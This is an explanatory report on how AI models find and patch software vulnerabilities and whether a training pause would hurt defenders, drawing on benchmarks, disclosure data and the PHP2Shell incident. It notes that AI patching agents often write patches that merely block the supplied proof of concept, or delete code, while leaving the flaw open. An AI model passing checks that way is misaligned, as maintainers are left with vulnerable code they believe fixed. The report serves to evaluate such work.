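Spending more on a model does not help once it is stuck. In AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first eleven steps and then stalled, although it had tokens left. Cost also depends on the model. On tasks that both could solve every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost AISI $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so a defender could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

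New models also lower the cost of finding flaws. In the gateway study, GPT-5.6 Luna found 105.5 flaws per run for about $12, while the older GPT-5.5 found 86.5 for about $108. A pause would delay further savings unless it allowed developers to release small, cheap models. The loss would be modest, since search is already a minor part of the cost of an accepted fix.

Harnesses could also improve without a new model. When the 24 configurations rechecked their own reports, they discarded 455 real defects that they had not reported elsewhere in the same run, about a tenth of the real defects they had found. A better check might recover many of them.

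### Which finds would wait for a new model

A halt on training today would leave Mythos Preview in use, so the Firefox comparison instead shows what defenders could lose if access were restricted, or would have lost if a pause had begun in February 2026. Under that earlier pause, Mozilla would still have had Opus 4.6 and could still have built its harness, which was already finding flaws that required complex reasoning. It would probably have found some of the 271 flaws anyway. The share that would have been delayed is unknown, because nobody has run Opus 4.6 through the finished harness on the same code with the same budget.

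Two bugs that Mozilla has published suggest which kinds of flaw might need a better model to find. The first involves a setting that makes a table cell span all the remaining rows. The setting bypassed the browser's limit on how many rows a cell can span, so a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit number. A very short test page triggers it. An agent could find this bug by checking what happens to one unusual value, so more searching with ordinary models would probably be enough. The second bug is 15 years old and involves the element that labels a group of fields in a form. It occurs only when several rare conditions in distant parts of the browser coincide. Finding it takes a long chain of correct reasoning, in which a weaker model is more likely to go wrong however often it tries. Mozilla doesn't identify the model that found either bug.

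For most software, running current models more would probably find more flaws than waiting for the next model. Few owners have searched their code with several models, and in the gateway study a second model or a second run usually found more additional flaws than an upgrade did. This applies especially to business applications and web services, where cheap models already find dozens of flaws in one run, and to the many open-source libraries that no agent has searched properly.

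Browsers, operating system kernels and cryptographic libraries are more likely to be exceptions. Their owners have already run strong models over much of the code, so the remaining flaws are more often ones that those models miss. Anthropic said in May that generally available models could find many vulnerabilities but not the most sophisticated ones. A later model may similarly find flaws that Mythos Preview misses, and a pause would delay their discovery. But Mozilla's engineers have seen no bug from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which gives some reason to think that people could find some of these flaws during a pause, though far more slowly.

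## Whether AI-written patches hold up

A correct patch removes the cause of a flaw, keeps the program's intended behaviour and adds no new flaw. People who disagree about AI-written patches often judge them by different standards, and some count a patch as successful if it only stops the supplied proof of vulnerability from working.

Suppose the greeting server gains a second feature, and both features copy the visitor's name with one shared function:

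```c
void copy_name(char *dst, const char *src) {
    strcpy(dst, src);
}

void greet(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    if (strlen(input) > 15) return;  /* the patch */
    copy_name(name, input);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}

void farewell(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    copy_name(name, input);
    printf("Goodbye, %s\n", name);
}
```

An agent receives the 40-letter name that crashes `greet` and adds the marked line. This time the length is right, so no name can overflow the buffer in `greet`, and the proof no longer works. But a 40-letter name sent to `farewell` still overflows the buffer there, because `copy_name` copies the name without being given the buffer's size. A correct patch would pass that size to `copy_name` and make it stop copying before it overflows the buffer.

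A patch can also fix a vulnerability but break something else in the program. If the server refused every name longer than ten letters, neither buffer could overflow, but users with longer names couldn't log in.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty AI-written patch for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. The mruby compiler passes up to 14 arguments to a function one by one and packs 15 or more into an array. In one situation it miscounted and passed 15 arguments without packing them. The part of mruby that runs the program treated them as an array anyway and read memory it should not have. The developers corrected the count. An AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed, which stopped the supplied proof of concept from working. A similar operation on arrays could still trigger the flaw, and some inputs that caused no crash could silently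 produce wrong answers.

### How a patching agent works

Google DeepMind announced its patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025. The agent first diagnoses the bug, using a debugger, a code browser, static analysis and fuzzing. In one of Google's examples, the crash report showed a buffer overflow, but the cause was a mistake in how the program kept track of nested XML elements.

The agent then drafts a fix and tests it much as the systems in DARPA's contest did, by replaying the proof and running regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Next, a second model compares the old code with the new for changes in behaviour and sends the patch back if it finds a problem. A person reviews the patch before it goes to the project.

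The faulty repair to `greet` would probably pass the replay and the regression tests, because neither is likely to send a long name to `farewell`. The critic could find the other caller of `copy_name`, but only if it looked beyond the changed lines. If the critic missed that caller, the human reviewer would have to catch the mistake.

By the time of the announcement, open-source projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes, some in programs with millions of lines of code. This shows that models from 2025 could write patches that maintainers wanted, given enough checking. The count can't be used as a success rate because it leaves out candidates that failed a check. *AutoPatchBench* (Meta, 2025) reports that an earlier Google system had fixed only 15% of the fuzzing crashes in an internal collection.

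### 1Password's 26% and Trail of Bits' 86%

The best-known criticism of AI-written patches is *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, published in August 2026 by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws, including "Copy Fail" in the Linux kernel and others in Chrome and the mail server Exim.

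The researchers chose six flaws that owners had disclosed between late March and mid-May 2026. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the researchers avoided older flaws because models may have seen the fixes in training. The researchers also chose only flaws whose official fix involved several files, functions or code paths. The six are therefore much harder to fix than a typical flaw, and news coverage often failed to mention this.

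Each model wrote 540 patches for each flaw. The researchers used nine different prompts and three ways of working, from a single attempt to free exploration, and repeated each combination 20 times. They discarded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The rest fell into three groups:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw completely and did not change anything else.
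- 20.1% fixed the flaw but also changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

Nearly all of the last group left the original flaw open without adding a new one. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, these made up 49.3% of all patches. Another 2.3% replaced the old flaw with a new one, and 2.2% left the old flaw open and added another.

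Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, replied in September. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation: some of 1Password's prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings, not the highest available. By Trail of Bits' count, 86% of the patches it considered (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit.

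The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. The patch to `greet` counts towards the 86% because it blocks the exploit the agent received, but 1Password counts it as a failure because `farewell` is still vulnerable. A patch that blocks the exploit by rejecting valid names also counts towards the 86% but not the 26%. Trail of Bits' figure also covers only about half as many patches. Trail of Bits itself said that 86% was far too high as a measure of complete repair.

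Both sides also had something at stake. Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet jointly with OpenAI, and its engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. They submitted 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects in the first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). 1Password's paper had criticised two of the programme's patches. Hussain (2026) says in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that all three of the paper's authors had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, thought the study fell well short of academic standards and asked 1Password to correct or retract it.

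The grading is a more serious weakness than the prompts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 graded their own patches and each other's, and 1Password averaged the grades. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), points to a passage in the paper where the researchers compared these grades with their own and found that the two matched only 65.9% of the time.

The post calls the report false, but the errors it describes made the models look better than they were. The Linux maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in their next change. Of the 783 AI patches for that flaw, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in only 24. If all 248 count as new flaws, the share of patches that added a flaw rises from 4.5% to about 8%. The graders also approved many Chrome patches that moved the flaw to another part of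 the code. The true share of complete fixes could therefore be below 26%, although nobody has regraded the patches for the other four flaws by hand.

A better objection in the same post is that 1Password had no human baseline. Experienced kernel maintainers made the same off-by-one error as the models, so people might also do badly on flaws this hard. The older figure of about 7% for incomplete security fixes doesn't show whether they would, because most of those fixes were probably much simpler.

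1Password published a revision on October 26, without Hoodlet's involvement. The main percentages stayed the same, but the claims became narrower. The paper's title now refers to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", and the accompanying post, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), acknowledges that the test's constraints may have held the agents back. The stated hypothesis also changed, in a way that makes the results look more surprising. The August paper's hypothesis was that more than 30% of patches would fail or add a flaw, but according to the revised post, the researchers expected more than 67% to succeed.

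In the revised post, 31% of patches were complete fixes when the prompt contained correct information, compared with 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the repair. (flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% and 15.2% from the original paper, probably for a different selection of prompts or a looser definition of a fix.) A Japanese summary of the revised paper, 山下 (2026), *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, gives the most useful figures. It reports that 24.7% of patches were complete fixes when the prompt gave no advice on the fix, but only 7.4% were when it suggested a plausible but wrong fix.

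Trail of Bits was therefore right that bad instructions do a lot of damage. But bad instructions don't explain the low average, because agents given no advice did about as badly. The ban on testing in some prompts and the default reasoning settings could still explain part of the low average.

### PatchBench

The best evidence on less extreme flaws comes from PatchBench, a benchmark that Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in September 2026. They built it because an older benchmark had become too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, wrote patches that stopped the supplied proof of concept from working for 97.3% of the 300 flaws in the older benchmark.

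Much of that success was misleading. About a quarter of the patches from three leading agents closely resembled the developers' published fix, which suggests that the models had memorized it. The agents also tended to edit whatever function appeared in the crash report. The developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the functions in the report, but 64% of Codex's patches for these flaws still changed one of those functions.

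PatchBench makes both shortcuts much less useful. Its 213 flaws come from 32 C and C++ projects, and the correct repair is always outside the functions in the crash report. Shen and colleagues moved each flaw into a newer version of the program, rewrote the code around it and prepared a correct patch by hand. They then used fuzzing to produce variants of each proof, usually a few dozen, along with harmless inputs. An agent's patch had to stop every variant, give the same output as the correct patch on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests.

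On average, the eleven agents stopped the supplied proof 83.1% of the time but correctly repaired only 45.3% of the flaws. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the proofs and correctly repaired 59.2% of the flaws. For 67 of the 213 flaws, no agent produced a correct repair.

About half of Codex's wrong patches that stopped the proof were local checks like the one in `greet`. Other agents made cruder mistakes. Buttercup, Trail of Bits' system from the DARPA contest, stopped an overflow in a network traffic analyser by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. Shen and colleagues also reviewed by hand the Codex patches that passed the full set of tests, and found that 7.1% still left part of the cause in place.

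These scores are lower than agents would get on an average flaw, because only 92 of the 300 flaws in the older benchmark had to be repaired outside the code listed in the crash report. Agents do better on the DARPA contest's flaws, which were designed to include easy ones. In early 2026, the best combinations of agent and model correctly repaired about 45 of the 63, or 71%, according to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*. Overall, agents from the first half of 2026 could probably fix most ordinary flaws once somebody had proved they were real, about half of those where the cause was far from the crash, and perhaps a quarter of the most complex.

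### Near-equal scores and few rollbacks

Results look much better on PatchEval, which tests models on publicly known vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. Open-weight models score 80%, compared with 81 to 84% for closed models. If open-weight models are that close, defenders already have a good tool for writing patches that no pause or access restriction could take away.

The scores probably make the models look more alike than they are. PatchEval uses old public flaws, so the fixes may have been in a model's training data. A test that most models nearly pass also shows little of the difference between them. On PatchBench, patches from GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped almost the same share of the supplied proofs of concept, but GPT-5.6 Sol repaired many more flaws correctly. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models had caught up in finding and proving flaws in real software,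 but they did not report the same for patching, which they call the least measured task.

The other result comes from OpenAI, which reports a rollback rate of 0.53%, or about one fix in 190, for Defense Factory, its programme for repairing vulnerabilities with AI. Unlike benchmark results, this rate reflects how patches perform in use, and it suggests that the fixes rarely break anything badly enough for someone to withdraw them.

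But a rollback rate is a poor measure of whether patches remove the flaw. Developers withdraw a patch when users complain, as they would if a server turned Christopher away. Users wouldn't complain about the patch to `greet`, because the server works normally until an attacker tries `farewell`. Even when developers discover that a patch is incomplete, they usually keep it and add another. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of security fixes later turn out to be incomplete or open to bypass. A rollback rate would miss most of these, and recent fixes have also had less time to fail.

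The older 7% figure for incomplete security fixes is thirteen times the Defense Factory's rollback rate. OpenAI's fixes may be better than average, but this comparison can't show that because the two rates measure very different things. A more useful check would be to have experts attack a random sample of the fixes a year later and count how many they can bypass.

### Newer models or better checks

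PatchBench allows a fairly clean comparison of models, because Shen and colleagues ran six of them in the same open-source harness, OpenHands, with at most $5 for each flaw. Each pair below consists of a weaker and a stronger model from the same company:

| Model | Stopped the supplied proof | Also stopped the variants | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
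| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |

The stronger model correctly repaired 10 to 16 more flaws per hundred. Team Atlanta found a similar improvement on the contest's flaws, where correct repairs rose from 33 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 to about 45 a year later. The share of correct patches rose from about 62% to 80%, and the number of wrong patches fell from roughly 20 to 11. Newer models write markedly better patches, and a pause would hold back further improvement of this kind.

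Spending more on the same agent helps little. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no gain beyond $15. Repeated searches keep finding new flaws, but an agent that has misunderstood the cause of a flaw tends to keep repairing the wrong place.

A better harness helps some models. Opus 4.8 repaired 47.9% of the flaws when run in OpenHands and 56.8% when run in Anthropic's own Claude Code, a gain almost as large as that from replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well in OpenHands and Codex, but only half as well in RoboDuck, Theori's contest system, which often stopped before producing a patch. The contest systems divide the work into fixed steps partly because earlier models planned badly, and those steps now hinder better models.

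Using several agents also helps. Between them, the eleven agents repaired 146 of the 213 flaws, 20 more than Codex repaired alone. 1Password paid between $2 and $3 per attempt, so a defender could afford to collect several candidate patches for every flaw, but working out which one is correct is the hard part.

Better testing would help with that, and most of it doesn't depend on a new model. With GPT-5, about 54 of every 100 flaws get a patch that stops the supplied proof but is wrong, and 42 get a correct one. Running the variants against these patches removes about half of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. A reviewer would then see about 65 wrong patches for every 100 correct ones, compared with 69 from GPT-5.6 Sol without the variants. In the Claude and Gemini pairs too, the weaker model with the extra test leaves fewer wrong patches for each correct one than the stronger model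 without it. Shen and colleagues generated the variants with 20 minutes of fuzzing per flaw, which most projects that already use fuzzing could manage.

Testing removes wrong patches but doesn't write correct ones, so GPT-5 still leaves 16 more flaws in every hundred for somebody else to repair. It is also harder to check whether a patch has changed the program's behaviour. Shen and colleagues could compare each patch with a correct one, but a maintainer with a new flaw has no correct version. They can compare the patched program with the old one, but some of the differences will be intended.

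Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a person who understands a complex flaw well enough to review a patch for it could often have written the patch. If so, an AI patch that might be wrong saves an expert little time on the hardest flaws. It saves much more on simple flaws, where the whole repair may be a corrected length check. Anthropic advised 1Password to check patches by running them, not just reading them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers for now.

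For most flaws, defenders could improve their patches faster through better testing and review than by waiting for the next model. They would also have better models during a pause than the ones PatchBench tested, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are already in use. A pause would mainly hurt the repair of complex flaws, where the best agents from the first half of 2026 failed about half the time or more and extra spending hardly helped. Until a better model arrived, the code's maintainers would have to write many of those repairs themselves while also reviewing everything else that agents send them.

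## From a report to an installed fix

A correct patch protects users only after a maintainer accepts and releases it and the users install the new version. Anthropic's public dashboard, which counts the flaws its models have found in open-source software, is the best record of how slow the first step can be.

### Anthropic's reports in May and November

On May 22, 2026, Anthropic had sent reports to 281 open-source projects. By November 2, Anthropic had sent them to 680, and the totals had changed as follows:

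| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Over those five months, maintainers patched about 23 of the flaws a week, while Anthropic added roughly 150 reports a week.

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were still inside the usual 90-day disclosure period, the count left out some fixes, and maintainers had too much to do.

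The 90-day period no longer explains much, because every report in the May total was more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch. The real share is probably higher because some of the patches must have been for later reports, although any duplicates in the May total would lower it.

Undercounting is harder to judge, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then has to use Claude to search for the patch, and nobody knows how many patches the search misses. The count also includes some fixes that would have happened without Anthropic's report, but this error is smaller.

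Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%, so they have read the reports on most of the unpatched flaws. Some of the responses may have been refusals, but many of these flaws are probably waiting for somebody to write, review and release a fix.

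Reports that an outside security firm had reviewed were fixed more often than those Anthropic sent directly, though most in both groups had no known patch. Lbath and colleagues count fixes for 464 of 1,871 reviewed reports (25%) and 165 of 3,216 direct reports (5%). The dashboard's split differs by nine reports. Direct reports may include false alarms, which need no patch, and they tend to be less serious. The firms check the most serious candidates first, whereas in May the model had rated only 175 of 1,129 direct reports as high or critical. The gap therefore reflects more than the value of outside review.

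Reports also queue before they reach the maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of them. Somebody had already reported some of the other 4,147, and Anthropic says many others are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Anthropic could shorten this queue by paying more reviewers, but that would leave more reports waiting for the volunteer maintainers to handle.

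### Outsiders' reports and owners' own searches

Lbath and colleagues compare Anthropic's results with those of other programmes, some of which are older than AI agents:

| Programme | How reports reach the owner | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the owner's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero | Selected by experts | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected | 87 | 94% |
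| Fuzzing Brain | Selected | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 5 to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, compared with 58 to 94% of the flaws reported through the other programmes. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the method of reporting can't explain the whole gap. For instance, XBOW's count dates from June 2025, when its agent had only recently started sending reports.

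Comparing OSS-Fuzz with syzbot is fairer, because both are automated fuzzing services that predate AI agents and both figures cover fixes within 90 days. OSS-Fuzz's reports arrive as part of a project's normal work, while syzbot sends its reports to Linux kernel developers from outside. The kernel's bugs may simply be harder to fix, but syzbot's low rate still shows that maintainers were leaving most bulk reports unfixed well before language models began to write them.

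Submitting a finished patch may help get a flaw fixed. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches that Patch the Planet submitted but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. Its engineers may have written patches mainly for the flaws that maintainers most wanted to fix, so having a patch probably explains only part of the difference.

Companies that search their own code get fixes out much faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from all of Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic says this is mainly because a company can change its own code without going through coordinated disclosure or waiting for a volunteer. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many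 patches as usual. Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft have also shipped many times more fixes than before.

These figures leave out the flaws that the companies found but didn't fix, so they can't be used to calculate fix rates. They do show that human capacity to fix flaws can grow more than the backlog argument assumes, at least where an employer can assign paid engineers to the work. A better model would probably lead to more fixes at Microsoft within weeks, while at a volunteer project its findings would more often be added to the backlog.

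### Sending maintainers less

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once. Many senders could not answer a maintainer's follow-up questions because they did not understand the flaw their agent had found.

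A maintainer of the image-processing library ImageMagick says it takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand one security report. At that rate, 200 reports would take 100 to 200 hours, not including the time needed to fix the bugs.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its parent company Microsoft tried sending far fewer reports. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) gives the steps:

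1. Microsoft's security model, MAI Cyber, scanned the code.
2. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers reproduced each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a specific fix.
4. Only then did the maintainers receive a report.

By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. Checking took the team about two days per project. Even if all seven researchers worked full time on those days, the total was at most 84 working days, or less than one per report.

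A fix rate of 56% so soon is more than twice that of any bulk programme in the table. The six projects, which include ImageMagick and the networking library Netty, all receive money from GitHub's security fund, so they may have been better prepared than most. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model along with the results, which gave it a reason to present them well. But the pilot's method is mostly careful human work, and defenders could copy it during a pause. One of Netty's maintainers said that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depends entirely on maintainers' limited time.

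The step from 55 fixes to 14 releases is easy to overlook. A fix in a project's source code reaches ordinary users only when the project releases its next version, and most projects bundle many changes into each release.

### How long a fix takes

Software companies take about as long to fix reported flaws as they did a decade ago. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software companies and gives them 120 days to respond. Among the flaws that companies fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixes.

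The deadline may explain much of this stability, since companies tend to finish work shortly before it is due. The median also leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. If a company that used to fix nine out of ten reports now receives five times as many but fixes the same number at the same speed, its median stays the same while its backlog grows. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so we can't tell from these figures how companies treat flaws found by AI.

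Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. This average has a similar problem. The programme was only a few months old, so a flaw that would take six months to fix could not yet have been included.

Chrome's public bug tracker is more encouraging. Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those flaws may have been easier to fix or better documented, but a well-staffed team can evidently handle AI-generated reports quickly.

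Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers less time to fix a flaw before its details become public. The current limit is 90 days. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will aim to share details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it is not, or once a patch is out. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days, and Anthropic will normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It also promises to suggest a fix where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports.

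The new limit for serious flaws is less than a third of the median time in the Zero Day Initiative sample, and even Chrome, at its usual pace for outside reports, would miss it without an extension. Unless maintainers speed up, more flaws will become public before a fix exists. But keeping a flaw secret for a long time helps less now that others may well find it in the meantime. The Linux kernel's developers already ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public.

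Some organisations have shortened their release cycles. Canonical, which makes the Linux-based operating system Ubuntu, had issued regular kernel updates every four weeks since August 2023, as Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)* explains. In September 2026 it announced a two-week cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day of the cycle, its average wait for the next release falls from two weeks to one. Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public.

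Canonical attributes only part of the extra work to AI. The Linux kernel's developers now issue their own CVE records and assign one to almost any bug that can affect a running system, so some of the new records would not have existed under the old rules.

### Installing the fix

Organisations are slow to install fixes, even for flaws that attackers are known to be using. In 2025 they fully dealt with only 26% of such flaws, according to a report by the telecoms company Verizon that Lbath and colleagues cite. They probably did no better with other flaws, which are less urgent.

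Automatic updates help less than one might expect. In an older study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent updates took 27 days to reach half of them, compared with 41 days when users had to act. Libraries add another delay, since each program that uses one needs its own update. Tools can propose these updates automatically, and in one study projects accepted 65% of the proposed security updates. Only 3% of the updates broke the program's build. Even so, another study found that most projects kept outdated libraries.

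The delay matters more once the fix is public. An attacker who compares the old `greet` with the repaired one will see a new line that rejects long names, and needs little more to work out the attack. Turning a fix into an attack used to take considerable skill in complex software, but AI models can now do it even for browsers. This doesn't require a restricted model like Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, built attacks on six Firefox releases using only the information that was public when each came out.

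More patches can therefore leave organisations that are slow to install them worse off for a time. If developers publish twice as many fixes and a hospital installs them no faster, the hospital runs more software with publicly known flaws. A better model that found and patched more flaws would do little for that hospital until somebody installed the patches.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two critical flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, show how these delays combine. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and about 70% of websites run PHP.

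- **2024:** Researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP. Nobody could exploit them at the time, so the maintainers left them unfixed, as Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts. The vulnerable code was already more than ten years old.
- **2026, before October:** A team at the security group Calif, with some help from AI, built working exploits and told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. Two other parties also reported one of the flaws.
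- **October 17:** Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, four days before a fix was available, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
- **October 20:** Technical details leaked a day before the planned announcement, as Poireault reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). That evening, a request that looked like an exploit reached the decoy servers of a security company, about 16 hours before the fix (OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026)).
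- **October 21:** PHP released four fixed versions. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had installed. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found that evening that available reports did not establish how many attacks had succeeded.
- **October 22:** Mass attempts had begun shortly after the release, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
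- **October 26:** Researchers revealed another serious PHP2Shell bug, which did not get an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, 2026).
- **October 30:** Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.
- **November 4:** A post-mortem showed that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reported that a new exploit, which chained flaws together, was doing serious damage to servers.

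The longest delay was the two years in which people knew about the problem but nobody fixed it. A stronger model might have shortened that delay by showing in 2024 that the bugs were exploitable, which supports the lost-tools argument. The case also supports the catch-up argument, because AI helped turn a seemingly harmless bug into a danger to most of the web before the fix was out. More simply, the maintainers could have fixed the bugs at any point without waiting for proof that they were exploitable, although doing this for every suspicious bug would give a project even more work.

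Once the fix existed, installation went better than usual for many sites, probably because the danger was so widely reported. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. Few of the thousands of flaws that agents find will get that much attention. Servers on older versions of PHP were harder to patch because the official release fixed only versions 8.2 and later, and some needed a fix adapted for their version.

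### Whether attacks are coming sooner

If AI were already helping attackers exploit new flaws faster, the time between disclosure and the first attack should be shrinking. Lbath and colleagues looked for this trend in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, with no upward trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, compared with one or two days in earlier years.

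Attackers had already become much faster before AI agents could find flaws in real software. The security company Mandiant measures the average time between a patch and the first observed attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. For 2025 Mandiant estimates minus 7 days, meaning that on average attacks began a week before the patch. Installing fixes promptly can't stop those early attacks, but it does limit how long they keep working.

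Attackers have nevertheless started to use AI agents, and Lbath and colleagues cite several incidents. In one campaign, which Gambit Security described in September 2026, autonomous agents were breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 each. But Lbath and colleagues know of no source that attributes a measurable share of all intrusions to such agents.

Campaigns like this could grow without changing the CISA figures, which cover only CVE records published up to mid-July and measure how soon attackers use a new flaw, not how many organisations they attack. An attacker who uses an agent to try a two-year-old flaw on ten thousand companies may break into many of those that never installed the fix, without adding to the count of newly exploited flaws.

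Those companies could protect themselves by installing a fix that already exists, and that fix would still be available if the next model were delayed. The flat record is harder to interpret. Lbath and colleagues think defenders may have handled the extra findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues capture.

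## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

If today's models can find nearly all the flaws in a program, a thorough search leaves few for later models to find, and a later pause does defenders little harm. But if each better model finds flaws that earlier ones missed, a pause delays both the repair of those flaws and the day when attackers can find them.

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, so researchers infer how many remain from changes in the rate of discovery or from how often two people find the same flaw.

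### Sparse or plentiful

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla looked for a fall in the number of flaws left to find in mature software and saw no clear sign of one. If fixing flaws hardly reduces the number left, each disclosure takes effort and alerts attackers to a weakness on every unpatched machine, but makes the software only slightly safer.

A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter were more hopeful in *Milk or Wine*, which examines whether software security improves with age. They found that the rate of vulnerability reports for OpenBSD fell after years of audits. Lbath and colleagues cite both papers and consider the question open.

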